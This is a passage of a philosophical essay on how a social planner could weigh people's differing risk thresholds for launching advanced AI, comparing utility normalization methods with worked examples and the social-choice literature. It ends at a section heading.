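Without a separate measure of welfare, a planner has to choose the common unit, and can use any of the three gaps in welfare between the outcomes. The gap between catastrophe and the pause is the value of the life people already have, the gap between the pause and success is what AI would add, and the gap between catastrophe and success is everything at stake. The planner sets one of these gaps equal for everybody, and each person's choices then determine the sizes of their other two.

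### The arithmetic

The present-life scale sets catastrophe to 0 and the pause to 1 for everyone. By the threshold formula, success is then worth 1/(1 − x_i) to person i. Since catastrophe is at 0, this is also the person's weight. It comes to 1.02 for Bob and the other cautious people, 1.43 for Ann and the other moderates, and 33.33 for Carl. Multiplying each weight by the person's threshold and adding up gives

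x* = (6 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.43 + 32.33) / (6 × 1.02 + 3 × 1.43 + 33.33) = 33.74 / 43.74 ≈ 77%.

The equal-gain scale sets the pause to 0 and success to 1. Everyone's gain, w_i·x_i, is then 1, so the weight must be 1/x_i. That is 50 for each cautious person, 3.33 for each moderate and 1.03 for Carl, and

x* = 10 / (6 × 50 + 3 × 3.33 + 1.03) ≈ 10 / 311 ≈ 3.2%.

Range normalization sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. For all ten people these are catastrophe and success, so every weight is 1 and the social threshold is the plain mean:

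x* = (6 × 2% + 3 × 30% + 97%) / 10 = 19.9%.

| | Present-life scale | Equal-gain scale | Range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each cautious person (2%) | 1.02 | 50 | 1 |
| Weight of each moderate person (30%) | 1.43 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Weight of the bold person (97%) | 33.33 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Social threshold | 77.1% | 3.2% | 19.9% |
| Social threshold without the bold person | 13.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |

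The present-life scale gives more weight to bold people. Carl's choices imply that success would be worth about 33 times as much to him as his present life. If all present lives count the same, he must have an enormous amount to gain, and he gets 76% of the total weight. The equal-gain scale gives more weight to cautious people. Bob's choices imply that his present life is worth 49 times as much to him as what AI would add, so if all gains count the same, he must have an enormous amount to lose. On this scale, the six cautious people together get 96% of the weight.

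Range normalization gives neither group extra weight, but an extreme threshold still has a large effect on a plain mean. Carl has a tenth of the weight but supplies almost half of the sum, so removing him lowers the result from 19.9% to 11.3%. Removing him lowers it from 77% to 13.5% on the present-life scale and barely changes it on the equal-gain scale.

The equal-gain scale is just as sensitive to extreme caution. If one of the six cautious people would accept a risk of only 0.1% instead of 2%, that person's weight would rise from 50 to 1,000, and the social threshold would fall from 3.2% to 0.8%. Under range normalization, the threshold would fall from 19.9% to 19.7%.

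For any group whose thresholds all lie between 0 and 100%, the equal-gain scale gives the lowest answer and the present-life scale the highest, unless everyone has the same threshold. The equal-gain threshold is the harmonic mean of the individual thresholds (the number of people divided by the sum of 1/x_i), which never exceeds their ordinary mean. The present-life threshold is 100% minus the harmonic mean of the values 1 − x_i, so it is never below the ordinary mean. Someone who wants a lower or higher answer can therefore tell which scale to argue for before knowing the individual thresholds.

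### Why equal lives and equal gains conflict

Both of the lopsided scales rest on principles that sound egalitarian. One is that everyone's life should count equally, and the other is that everyone's share in the benefits of AI should count equally. The ten people's choices make it impossible to satisfy both. Carl's gain from success is 32.3 times the value of his present life, while Bob's is about 0.02 times the value of his. Carl's ratio is nearly 1,600 times Bob's, and no change of unit can alter that.

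The choice of scale only determines where the factor of 1,600 appears. Carl's gain counts 1,600 times as much as Bob's on the present-life scale, while Bob's present life counts 1,600 times as much as Carl's on the equal-gain scale. Range normalization divides the factor between gains and present lives, so Carl's gain counts 48.5 times as much as Bob's, and Bob's present life counts 33 times as much as Carl's.

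The last of these numbers is hard to accept. Suppose society has chosen the pause, Bob and Carl are both drowning, and a rescuer can reach only one of them. If each man cares only about his own survival, range normalization implies that the rescuer should save Bob, because Bob's life under a pause scores 0.98 and Carl's scores 0.03. Carl's score is low because he can imagine something he would like far more than his present life. Of the three scales, only the present-life scale gives the two rescues equal weight, which is probably the best argument for it.

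The equal-gain scale cannot represent people like Dora, who prefers the pause even to a safe success, because giving success a higher number than the pause would reverse her preference. The other two scales both put her at 0 for catastrophe, 0.8 for success and 1 for the pause. Her weight is 0.8, so range normalization gives everyone the same weight only if everyone ranks success first. If Dora joined the ten, the social threshold under range normalization would fall from 19.9% to 16.6%.

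### Relative utilitarianism and Arrow's condition

What economists call relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and chooses the option with the largest sum. With two outcomes, this is the same as majority voting, because each person gives 1 to the outcome they prefer and 0 to the other. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, accordingly describes her derivation of the method as close to a generalization of May's theorem, a classic result on majority rule.

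With more outcomes, the method conflicts with a condition from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose a launch carries a 20% risk. Ann and Carl both prefer it to a pause, so Arrow's condition makes their preferences count the same. Carl's preference is stronger in the sense that he would still choose the launch at 90%, but a planner can only discover this by looking at other options. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, conclude that basing comparisons between people on their preferences alone requires giving up Arrow's condition. They show that suitably weakened versions of his axioms lead only to relative utilitarianism.

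Part of Arrow's condition survives as a rule about redundant outcomes. An outcome is redundant if everybody considers it exactly as good as some gamble over the others. How people feel about a redundant outcome should not affect how society ranks the rest.

This rule alone excludes the present-life scale. Suppose there are three versions of the pause, in which Bob gets a pay rise, keeps his present pay or takes a pay cut, and nobody else cares which it is. The ordinary pause, where he keeps his present pay, is redundant because Bob considers it as good as some gamble between the rise and the cut, and everyone else is indifferent. If Bob grows more content with his present pay and his other preferences stay the same, his weight falls on the present-life scale, which uses the ordinary pause as its unit. Society's ranking of other outcomes could then change. Under range normalization his weight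 stays the same because his best and worst outcomes haven't changed.

That may be a reason to abandon the present-life scale, depending on whether the pause is just one outcome among many. Defenders of the scale can say that the pause is the life people actually have, and that a catastrophe would take that life from them. The axioms exclude this consideration because they treat an outcome purely as a position in people's rankings. This seems harmless when the outcomes are tax rates, but much less so when one of them is everyone's death.

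### Trading one person's chances against another's

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same method from what a planner's choices reveal. Suppose the planner can raise Bob's chance of his best outcome by one percentage point, at the expense of his worst, and everybody except Ann and Bob is indifferent. Under relative utilitarianism, the planner would always give up one percentage point of Ann's chance of her best outcome for this.

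Börgers and Choo derive this answer from three axioms and the requirement that society never overrides a unanimous preference. Separability requires the rate of exchange between Ann and Bob to depend only on their own preferences. Invariance requires that rate to stay the same when one of them changes their mind about a redundant outcome. Anonymity requires the planner to ignore people's identities.

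Invariance is the axiom that excludes the present-life and equal-gain scales. Anonymity and separability allow all three scales, because each scale calculates a person's weight from that person's own preferences, with the same formula for everyone. Anonymity does forbid using different scales for different people, which is why Dhillon thought that if any single axiom makes people's utilities comparable, it must be anonymity.

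The proof changes Bob's preferences step by step. Each step moves a single outcome up or down between his best and worst, and enough steps can turn his preferences into any others. Invariance keeps the rate of exchange fixed at every step, so his weight cannot depend on what he prefers. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

At each step, however, the proof assumes that everyone else is indifferent between three outcomes: the one that moves, Bob's best and Bob's worst. If Bob's worst outcome is everyone's death, the others must be people who don't mind whether they live or die. A planner may well refuse to let such people determine how to weigh the preferences of those who do mind.

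Börgers and Choo don't try to persuade such a planner. They call their approach positive rather than normative, meaning that it describes a planner who behaves in a certain way without recommending the behaviour. The approach also requires at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people. For the society of ten, that means more than 60 outcomes instead of three. Börgers and Choo consider this requirement reasonable in general, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States.

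Börgers and Choo also found errors in Dhillon's 1998 article, which developed the 1995 working paper. The errors affect the statement and proof of the main theorem, and Börgers and Choo did not know whether they could be repaired. Karni and Weymark still described the question as open in 2024. One of the other axiomatic results would therefore be a better basis for a policy.

### Impartiality between opposed preferences

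Karni and Weymark keep Harsanyi's conditions and add an axiom of impartiality, under which society should be indifferent between two gambles if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference as the difference in utility between the gambles on a 0-to-1 scale, which is equivalent to a percentage-point difference in the chance of getting one's best outcome instead of one's worst.

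If society consists only of Ann and Bob, this axiom is enough to settle the AI decision. A launch with a 16% risk of catastrophe gives each of them an expected utility of 0.84. Ann's utility for the pause is 0.70, so she would lose 0.14 if the launch were cancelled. Bob's is 0.98, so he would gain 0.14. Impartiality requires society to be indifferent between launching and pausing at this risk, which makes the joint threshold 16%, the same as with equal weights.

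The argument does not extend to all ten people with only three outcomes. The version of Harsanyi's theorem that Karni and Weymark use requires that, for each person, there is a pair of gambles between which only that person has a preference. This takes more outcomes than people, and it is impossible if any two people have identical preferences, as the six cautious people do. The planner would have to describe the future in more detail and find some differences in preferences among Bob and the other five cautious people.

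Even for two people, the comparison depends on whether 14 points mean as much for Ann as for Bob. Karni and Weymark give three reasons not to measure Ann's preference by, say, the square root of the difference in probability and Bob's by its cube. The difference itself is a natural measure of how much someone wants something, it makes expected utilities easy to compute, and it keeps equal claims equal when the planner makes the two gambles more alike by mixing each with the other. They admit that all three arguments are contentious and do not claim a compelling case for relative utilitarianism.

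Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 is easier to accept when that outcome is everyone's death, because it is the same event for everybody. In many other decisions, one person's worst outcome is ruin and another's is a mild disappointment, so setting both to 0 seems arbitrary. Giving everyone's best outcome the same value is more doubtful. Ann and Bob would live in the same world after a success, but the axiom also assumes that the difference in value between everyone's death and success is the same for both of them, and their choices cannot show that.

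### Hausman's argument

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman 1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that 0-to-1 scaling is the only option under one common view of welfare. On this view, people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be. Suppose Bob and Carl are both at the bottom of their rankings, with none of their preferences satisfied. Anyone who insists that Carl's bottom is lower than Bob's must be counting something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain, but on this view nothing else matters to welfare.

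Hausman also argues from a change in preferences. Suppose Carl, still at the bottom of his own ranking, comes to share all of Bob's preferences and is now at the bottom of Bob's ranking. None of his preferences was satisfied before and none is satisfied now, so his welfare has not changed. But if Bob's bottom were higher than Carl's, Carl would have become better off, which is a contradiction. By the same reasoning, everyone is equally well off at the top. vNM utilities then determine how well off people are between the two, provided that the utilities have an upper and a lower limit. If they don't, every outcome is infinitely far from the top and the bottom, and Hausman holds that comparison is impossible.

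This argument does not depend on a premise about fairness. It also does not directly support the 19.9% figure, because Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of. Success would be at 1 only for someone who cannot imagine anything better. Hausman concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off than others on his scale.

He thought the conclusion counted against the theory of welfare, because moral judgements require comparisons between people and the only comparisons the theory allows are ones hardly anybody believes. In an example from *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009), John is depressed even in the life he most prefers, while someone else is happy in the life they most prefer. Under the 0-to-1 rule, they are equally well off, so the rule's defenders have to call John's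 depression irrelevant.

In a reply also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub rejects Hausman's arguments that the 0-to-1 rule is the only one available. She also argues that if a conception of welfare had to yield ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible conceptions would fail along with the one Hausman attacks. Whoever is right, a planner who uses Hausman's argument for the rule must also accept the conception of welfare he was attacking.

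### Fact, fairness or convention

People who recommend 0-to-1 scaling often don't make clear what they are claiming. Asking what would change their minds is one way to find out. Sevilla argues that matching people's attitudes to their brain states could in principle show how much better off one person is than another. Suppose such research found that Carl would gain 1,600 times as much from success as Bob.

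If range normalization is meant as a factual claim about welfare, the brain-scan finding refutes it. Range normalization counts Carl's gain as 48.5 times Bob's, and the planner would have to correct that ratio to 1,600. Hausman's argument supports treating the scaling as a factual claim, but only for people who equate welfare with satisfied preferences, and they would deny that the brain scans had measured welfare.

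If the scaling is a fair rule that holds whatever the facts are, the finding doesn't affect it. Karni and Weymark take this position, treating people as if everyone had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this postulate rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also presents normalization as a way to give everyone an equal say, though it favors equalizing the variance of people's utilities instead of their range.

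A third possibility is that there are no facts about who gains more, and the planner just needs some unit. On that view, the brain research found something other than a difference in welfare. But if the unit is only a convention, the planner has no more reason to use the 19.9% than the 77% or the 3.2%, since all three scales are easy to state and apply. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, reports that the group's search for a principled way to normalize each person's utilities produced no clearly best method.

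Range normalization is easiest to defend as a fair rule. Equal lives and equal gains are also ideas about fairness, so anyone defending range normalization needs a reason to equalize the whole range. The best reason is probably that an equal change in anyone's threshold then has the same effect on the social threshold. If Carl's threshold rises from 97% to 98%, the social threshold rises by a tenth of a percentage point, and a rise in Bob's from 2% to 3% has the same effect. The present-life scale treats their present lives as equal, but it hardly gives them an equal say. On that scale, Carl's one-point rise raises the social threshold from 77.1% to 83.4%, while Bob's changes it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

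### People with little at stake

The main objection to range normalization is that it counts people with little at stake as much as people with a lot at stake. Suppose AI would not cure ageing, and Hugo, aged 98, has one month to live under a pause and two months after a success. If he cares only about the length of his own life, his threshold is 50%. Ida is ten, has 80 years ahead of her under a pause and will accept a risk of at most 2%. Range normalization gives them a joint threshold of 26%. If the planner instead measured both people's stakes in months of life, counting Ida's life under a pause as 960 months, the joint threshold would be 2.1%.

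The present-life scale does even worse here. It counts Hugo's one month as much as Ida's 80 years and gives 34%.

The usual reply is the postulate of equal capacity, which Karni and Weymark take from Robbins. A planner who gave more weight to people with a greater capacity for satisfaction would favour the enthusiastic over the easily contented, and many people would find that offensive even if the measurements were perfect. The postulate must have some limit. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of Hausman's paper objects that the 0-to-1 rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as important as a human's. Another commenter answers that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

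The reply works better against Carl than against Ida. Carl's claim to a larger share of the weight depends on how much he would value a longer life, which nobody else can check, while Ida's depends on the 80 years she has to lose, which anyone can count. Refusing to compare people's capacities for satisfaction doesn't justify ignoring the length of their lives.

How much this matters for AI depends on what success would bring. If AI mainly makes people richer, the old have far fewer years at stake than the young, so range normalization gives the old too much influence on any view that counts years. But if success gave everyone the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, Hugo and Ida would have the same number of years at stake. Weighting people by years would then give them equal weights, as range normalization does.

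## Choosing which outcomes set the scale

In the comparison of Hugo and Ida, the planner took two months of life as Hugo's best outcome because the decision offered him nothing better. If the list of outcomes also includes another 80 years for Hugo, two months cover only 1/480 of his range. The joint threshold then falls from 26% to 2.1%, the same as when the planner measured both people's stakes in months. Range normalization therefore requires deciding first which outcomes can count as a person's best and worst. A longer list gives a sensible result for Hugo, but it can reduce other people's influence for no good reason.

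### How wanting more can cost a person influence

Jack has 40 years left under a pause and would have 80 after a success. He values every year equally, so his utilities are 0 for catastrophe, 40 for the pause and 80 for success, and his threshold is 50%. Bob's threshold is 2%. Range normalization over these three outcomes gives both men a weight of 1 and a joint threshold of 26%.

Now suppose the planner adds a life of 1,400 years, the length Bostrom assumes, although no launch in this example could deliver it. Bob values such a life no more than success. Jack values it 17.5 times as much, so his scale now runs from 0 to 1,400 and the gap between catastrophe and success covers only 80/1,400 of it, or 0.057. The joint threshold becomes

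x* = (0.057 × 50% + 1 × 2%) / (0.057 + 1) ≈ 4.6%.

Neither man has changed his mind about catastrophe, the pause or success. Jack has lost most of his say over the actual decision because he wants something else far more. In general, a person's weight is

w_i = (u_i(S) − u_i(D)) / (u_i(best) − u_i(worst)),

the share of their whole range that lies between catastrophe and success.

Jack's case is formally the same as Hugo's, so a planner who accepts the longer list for Hugo but rejects it for Jack needs a reason. The best reason is probably that many people do live another 80 years, but nobody has ever lived 1,400.

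Adding an outcome that someone considers worse than death can make society more willing to launch, because it can reduce that person's weight and so raise the joint threshold. Suppose the list includes a future in which machines keep people alive in constant pain. Jack considers this no worse than death. Bob would rather die than accept more than a 10% chance of it, even if success were the only other possibility. With catastrophe at 0 and success at 100, the painful future scores −900 for him. His range is now 1,000, so his weight falls to 0.1 and the joint threshold rises to 45.6%.

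| Outcomes on the list | Jack's weight | Bob's weight | Joint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, pause, success | 1 | 1 | 26% |
| The same, plus a 1,400-year life | 0.057 | 1 | 4.6% |
| The same, plus a life of constant pain | 1 | 0.1 | 45.6% |
| The same, plus both | 0.057 | 0.1 | 19.5% |

Carl could lose influence in the same way. His 97% is already based on a 1,400-year life, but Bostrom calls that lifespan conservative because uploaded minds with backup copies could last far longer. If the planner adds a life that Carl values ten times as much as success, but nobody else values more than success, Carl's weight falls to 0.1. The threshold for the society of ten then drops from 19.9% to 12.3%, close to the 11.3% the other nine would have without him.

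There is no natural place to stop adding outcomes. If Jack values every additional year equally, he would always prefer a longer life to the longest one on the list. As the longest life on the list grows, his weight shrinks towards zero and the joint threshold falls towards Bob's 2%. If the list never ends, Jack has no best outcome, so the planner has nothing to set to 1. If Bob's utility has no limit either, the result depends on where the planner cuts off each man's scale and can fall anywhere between 2% and 50%. Peitler and Schlag avoid this problem by applying their axioms only to people who have a best and a worst alternative.

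Discounting the future would limit the effect of adding an endless life to the outcomes. If Jack discounted the future at 1% a year, an endless life would be worth only as much to him as 100 undiscounted years. His threshold would be 40%, and the joint threshold over the original three outcomes would be 21.1%. Adding an endless life would lower his weight only to 0.55 and the joint threshold only to 15.5%.

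### Feasible outcomes or all possible ones

Dhillon and Mertens point out that comparing how strongly people prefer one option to another requires further alternatives. A planner therefore has to decide which ones to use. Peitler and Schlag derive two answers, each by relaxing one of two conditions in Arrow's work. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, as they define it, the planner may not use anyone's preferences about alternatives outside the menu, which is their term for the set of feasible alternatives. Under menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating, removing an alternative from the menu must not change how the planner ranks the others.

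Either demand can look unreasonable. In the kindergarten example, an extra toy looks trivial once we compare it with how much each healthy child would mind dying, although none of those four deaths is on the menu. Against menu independence, Peitler and Schlag cite Sen's example of someone at dinner who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two.

No rule can meet both demands while treating people anonymously, respecting unanimity and ranking gambles in the vNM way. Peitler and Schlag therefore weaken one demand at a time, using the idea of a comparable alternative. An alternative is comparable if each person considers it exactly as good as some gamble over the others. The gamble may differ from person to person, while a redundant outcome must match the same gamble for everybody. A 60-year life is comparable because Jack considers it as good as a 75% chance of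 success with a 25% chance of catastrophe, and Bob also places it between those two outcomes. A 1,400-year life isn't comparable, because no gamble over catastrophe, pause and success is that good for Jack.

The first theorem keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives but weakens menu independence, so that the ranking must stay the same only when the alternatives removed are comparable. The planner must then normalize each person's utilities over the menu and add them up. As long as no launch can deliver a 1,400-year life, Jack and Bob's threshold is 26%, however much Jack would like one. If medicine later makes such a life feasible, the menu includes it and their threshold drops to 4.6%.

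The second theorem keeps menu independence but weakens the other requirement. The planner has to ignore preferences about alternatives outside the menu only if those alternatives are comparable. Each person's scale then covers all possible outcomes, including infeasible ones. Jack and Bob's threshold is 4.6% from the start and stays there if 1,400-year lives become feasible.

Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, or 8 for Jack and Bob and 24 for the society of ten. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the same axioms. The planner can reach the required number by listing lives of many lengths between zero and 80 years, which changes neither result.

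Peitler and Schlag recommend normalizing over everything possible for policymaking, because policymakers often face one decision after another and should rank options consistently. They recommend normalizing over the menu for bargaining, when nobody knows people's preferences outside the menu, or when the setting puts no natural limits on utility. Their own policy example, about the prices a monopolist charges students and adults, has natural limits, since a customer can do no better than buy at cost and no worse than buy nothing. The AI decision fits both recommendations, because it is a policy decision but has no natural limits, as nobody can name the best life that advanced AI could offer.

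Gonczarowski and Segev measure each person's range over the Pareto frontier, the set of alternatives from which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Alternatives that everyone would reject then have no effect on the scale. They report that Arrow called 0-to-1 scaling over all alternatives "extremely unsatisfactory" because it lacks this property. Their method would stop the life of constant pain from reducing Bob's influence, since both men prefer the pause to it. But both also prefer success to the pause and the pause to catastrophe, so success is the only one of those three outcomes on the frontier, and neither man has a range to measure.

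### Why scaling each decision separately produces cycles

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes narrow methods, which set a new scale for each decision, from broad methods, which use one scale for all the decisions someone might face. The paper is mainly about weighing rival moral theories, treating each theory like a person, but it presents its methods as relevant to comparisons between people too.

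With only two options, every narrow method becomes a majority vote, as range normalization does. So if the planner lists only a launch and a pause, the six cautious people decide, because they are the majority. A planner who normalizes over the menu can avoid this only by treating catastrophe, pause and success as the menu, even though nobody would choose catastrophe.

Majority votes can also form a cycle, in which every option loses to another. The paper proves this with three options and three theories weighted 40%, 30% and 30%. The same pattern can arise among ten people deciding when to launch AI. Four of them prefer launching now, then waiting 20 years, then a permanent pause. Three like a permanent pause best, but if AI is coming anyway they want it now, while they are alive to benefit. The other three want to wait 20 years and would prefer a permanent pause to launching now. Waiting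 then beats a permanent pause by seven votes to three, launching now beats waiting by seven to three, and a permanent pause beats launching now by six to four.

Scaling over all three options at once ends the cycle. If everyone's middle option lies halfway between their best and worst, launching now scores 5.5, waiting scores 5, and a permanent pause scores 4.5.

A broad method also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another, as Hugo and Ida's case seemed to require. But it is much harder to use, because the planner has to know where catastrophe and success lie among everything a person might ever have to choose between. The paper accepts this drawback because it seeks a standard of what is right. It leaves open which rules people should try to follow in practice, but a planner who has to produce a threshold needs such a rule.

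### Equal say

A planner could equalize a statistic other than the range. Sen mentioned a scale that amounts to equalizing the gap between a person's average and worst outcomes, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned the gap between the average and the best. Both wanted to show that equalizing the range is arbitrary. If catastrophe, pause and success count equally towards the average, Sen's alternative gives the society of ten a threshold of 26.6% and Sepielli's gives 15.0%.

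*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes choosing among such statistics by a principle of equal say, under which equally credible theories should have equal influence on decisions. The paper considers the objection that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. This objection does not apply when the principle is used to compare people's preferences.

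Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives both fail the test. A cautious person with a threshold of 2% values a pause almost as much as success, while a bold person with a threshold of 98% values it only slightly more than catastrophe. Their preferences are mirror images, so equal say seems to require giving them equal weights. Sen's alternative gives the bold person almost twice the cautious person's weight, and Sepielli's gives the cautious person almost twice the bold person's.

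Range normalization treats these two people equally, but the paper rejects it because of how it compares bipolar and outlier theories. A bipolar theory sorts nearly all options into two groups, while an outlier theory places most options close together and a few very far away. In the paper's example, Sophie has 1% credence in a bipolar theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in an outlier theory, a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. With equal ranges, a lie is as wrong on the first theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the second, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

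Kate has bipolar preferences because she cares only about whether she lives. She gives catastrophe 0 and every outcome in which she survives 1. Success is no better for her than a pause, so she would accept no risk to get it. Leo is an outlier who cares most about extreme futures. He gives a horrible future 0, a wonderful one 1, and catastrophe, pause and success 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, so his threshold is 50%. Range normalization over these five outcomes gives Kate ten times Leo's weight and produces a joint threshold of 4.5%.

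The paper tentatively favors equalizing the variance of each person's utilities, which is their average squared distance from their mean. Calculating the variance requires a measure, a set of numbers that fix how much each outcome counts towards the average. If the horrible and wonderful futures count for 1% each and the other three outcomes share the rest equally, Kate has less than twice Leo's weight and their threshold rises to 18%.

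Two ways of defining equal say precisely support using variance. One is to measure a person's influence by how far their utilities are from complete indifference, since someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has no influence on a sum. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. Other definitions of distance support giving everyone's utilities the same range or the same average distance from the median.

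The other approach borrows the idea of voting power. It considers how much a person can expect to benefit from a tiny amount of extra weight when we don't know what anyone else wants. Variance is the only statistic we can equalize to make this expected benefit, on the normalized scale, the same for everyone. If we count only the chance of changing the decision and ignore the size of the benefit, we should instead equalize the average gap between pairs of outcomes. The paper favors variance because both approaches can support it.

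The choice of statistic makes little difference when the only outcomes are catastrophe, pause and success. If the three outcomes are weighted equally, equalizing variance gives the society of ten a threshold of 20.3%, against 19.9% for equalizing the range. As long as everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order, equalizing variance can't give one person more than about 15% more weight than another. Equalizing the average distance from the median, or the average gap between pairs, gives exactly 19.9%. Choosing between these two statistics and the range matters only when there are more outcomes.

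### Who chooses the measure

With a richer set of outcomes, the measure can matter as much as the statistic. The next table uses Jack and Bob again and varies the measure of the 1,400-year life, while the rest is split equally among the other three outcomes.

| Measure of the 1,400-year life | Joint threshold, equal range | Joint threshold, equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 26% | 27.6% |
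| 0.1% | 4.6% | 21.6% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Under range normalization, a remote possibility has its full effect on the scale as soon as it is included among the outcomes. With variance normalization, its effect grows gradually with its weight in the measure. This seems better, but someone has to choose the weights.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* suggests using the probabilities a decision-maker would hold before seeing any evidence. If the scale used current probabilities, it would change as new evidence came in. For example, if a promising trial of an ageing drug raised the measure of a 1,400-year life from 0.1% to 1%, Jack and Bob's threshold would fall from 21.6% to 12.1%, even though neither man's preferences had changed.

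People also start from different probabilities. The paper answers that adding up different people's preferences already requires one fixed set of probabilities, so using variance creates no new problem. In practice, the planner has to choose that set. The ten people agree about the risk of catastrophe, but that doesn't settle how much weight to give a future that neither a launch nor a pause would bring. The planner also can't let each person set their own weights, because Jack could then gain influence by declaring that very long lives hardly count.

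*Intertheoretic utility comparison* is less favourable to variance, and finds that equalizing the range has the best formal properties of the methods it examines. One reason is that duplicate outcomes don't affect the range. Under variance, if every outcome on the list has the same measure, dividing catastrophe into ten kinds that everyone finds equally bad raises the society of ten's threshold from 20.3% to 22.7%. Dividing success into ten equally good kinds instead lowers it to 17.9%. A planner who notices the duplicates can prevent this by splitting the original outcome's measure among them.

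A commenter on the post would rather give a dollar, or a small fraction of everything a person owns, the same value on every scale, so that far-fetched possibilities don't determine the result. But giving a dollar equal value is risky. In Greta's society, it gave her about 16 times as much weight as anyone else.

### Fixing the list and reporting it

Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each application can justify almost any social choice. The simplest protection is to settle the list of outcomes before anyone knows the individual thresholds, and use it for everybody. For the AI decision, the list should probably contain the outcomes that a launch or a pause could lead to. Whether it includes a future of constant pain or a 1,400-year life would then depend on whether a launch could bring either about.

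The planner also has to decide how finely to divide success into outcomes. Suppose a successful launch would give Jack a 10% chance of living 1,400 years and a 90% chance of living 80. He would then live 212 years on average, and his threshold would rise to 81%. His joint threshold with Bob is 42% if the planner lists success as a single outcome. Listing the two kinds of success separately lowers Jack's weight to 0.15 and the joint threshold to 12%.

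One argument for the single entry is that the planner can choose whether to launch but not which kind of success follows. The same reasoning would justify merging success and catastrophe, because the planner can't choose between those either. Only the launch and the pause would then be left on the list, and the decision would become a majority vote again. No principle settles how far to merge outcomes, so the planner should calculate the result with both descriptions.

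Anyone who publishes a social threshold should name the best and worst outcomes on the list, explain who chose them, and report the threshold for at least one longer and one shorter list. Readers also need each group's weight and, if the planner equalized the variance, the measure used to calculate it. Jack and Bob's planner would report thresholds of 26% for the three outcomes and 4.6% with a 1,400-year life added, and explain which one the recommendation relies on.

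## People who want radically longer lives

Carl's enormous gain from success gives him 76% of the weight in the society of ten on the present-life scale. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism with a more extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximizing total utility then seems to require that everyone else "be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

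### Is Carl a utility monster?

Suppose a launch carries a 60% risk of catastrophe. On the present-life scale, it raises Carl's expected utility by 12.3 and lowers that of the other nine people by a total of 4.8. The planner therefore launches, although nine out of ten people would refuse. Carl resembles Nozick's utility monster in that his gain outweighs everyone else's losses. But he would die with everyone else in a catastrophe, and a successful launch would give Bob the same long life. Carl's preferences also lead the planner to impose a gamble on the others, whereas Nozick's monster takes resources that other people could have used.

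In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replied to Nozick that we can't really imagine such a being, because its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell uses this to explain why the example seems so damning. Readers picture a creature that can become only somewhat happier than it already is. They rightly judge that sacrificing everyone to it would be terrible, and mistake this for a judgement about the monster Nozick described.

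Carl is much easier to imagine, since he only wants more years of a familiar kind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a being's claims can become enormous through quantity even if there is a limit to how good any moment can feel. Parfit had already said this about population size, and it also applies to the length of a life.

Chappell considers a monster that gets another century of excellent life from each sacrifice, but he doubts that the value of extra years simply adds up. He argues that it would seem irrational to give up 50 guaranteed good years for an even chance of 100 good years or instant death, even if nobody aged. This may be because much of a life's value comes from projects that fit into a normal lifespan, so further years add only a little. Bostrom likewise thinks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining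 lifespan and dying immediately. He adds that they might still refuse if winning also brought them $10,000 or one more year.

Another reply to Nozick is that we should honour the monster's claim if it is real. Chappell defends this with a "negative utility monster", which can't be killed, lives for an extremely long time and suffers immensely at every moment. Suppose each unit of some unowned resource could spare either a human a week of mild suffering or the monster a year of agony. Chappell thinks it is very plausibly right to give the monster all of it. If so, one individual's interests can sometimes outweigh everyone else's. He finds it much less obvious that people should give up their own lives for the monster's relief, though he still considers that view defensible.

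A launch is closer to that harder case, because the other nine would be risking lives they already have. Carl also isn't in agony. Chappell suggests that Nozick's example may be persuasive because of the idea that benefits matter more to people who are worse off, but nothing in the society of ten makes Carl worse off than Bob under a pause.

The remaining option is to limit the monster's influence. Shulman and Bostrom note that methods designed to give everyone an equal say mostly prevent anyone from dominating through the strength of their preferences. They add that these methods ignore the emotional signs we ordinarily use to judge how badly someone wants something. Even if Carl were visibly desperate to live longer, range normalization would give him the same weight as anyone else.

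### How much of the 97% survives

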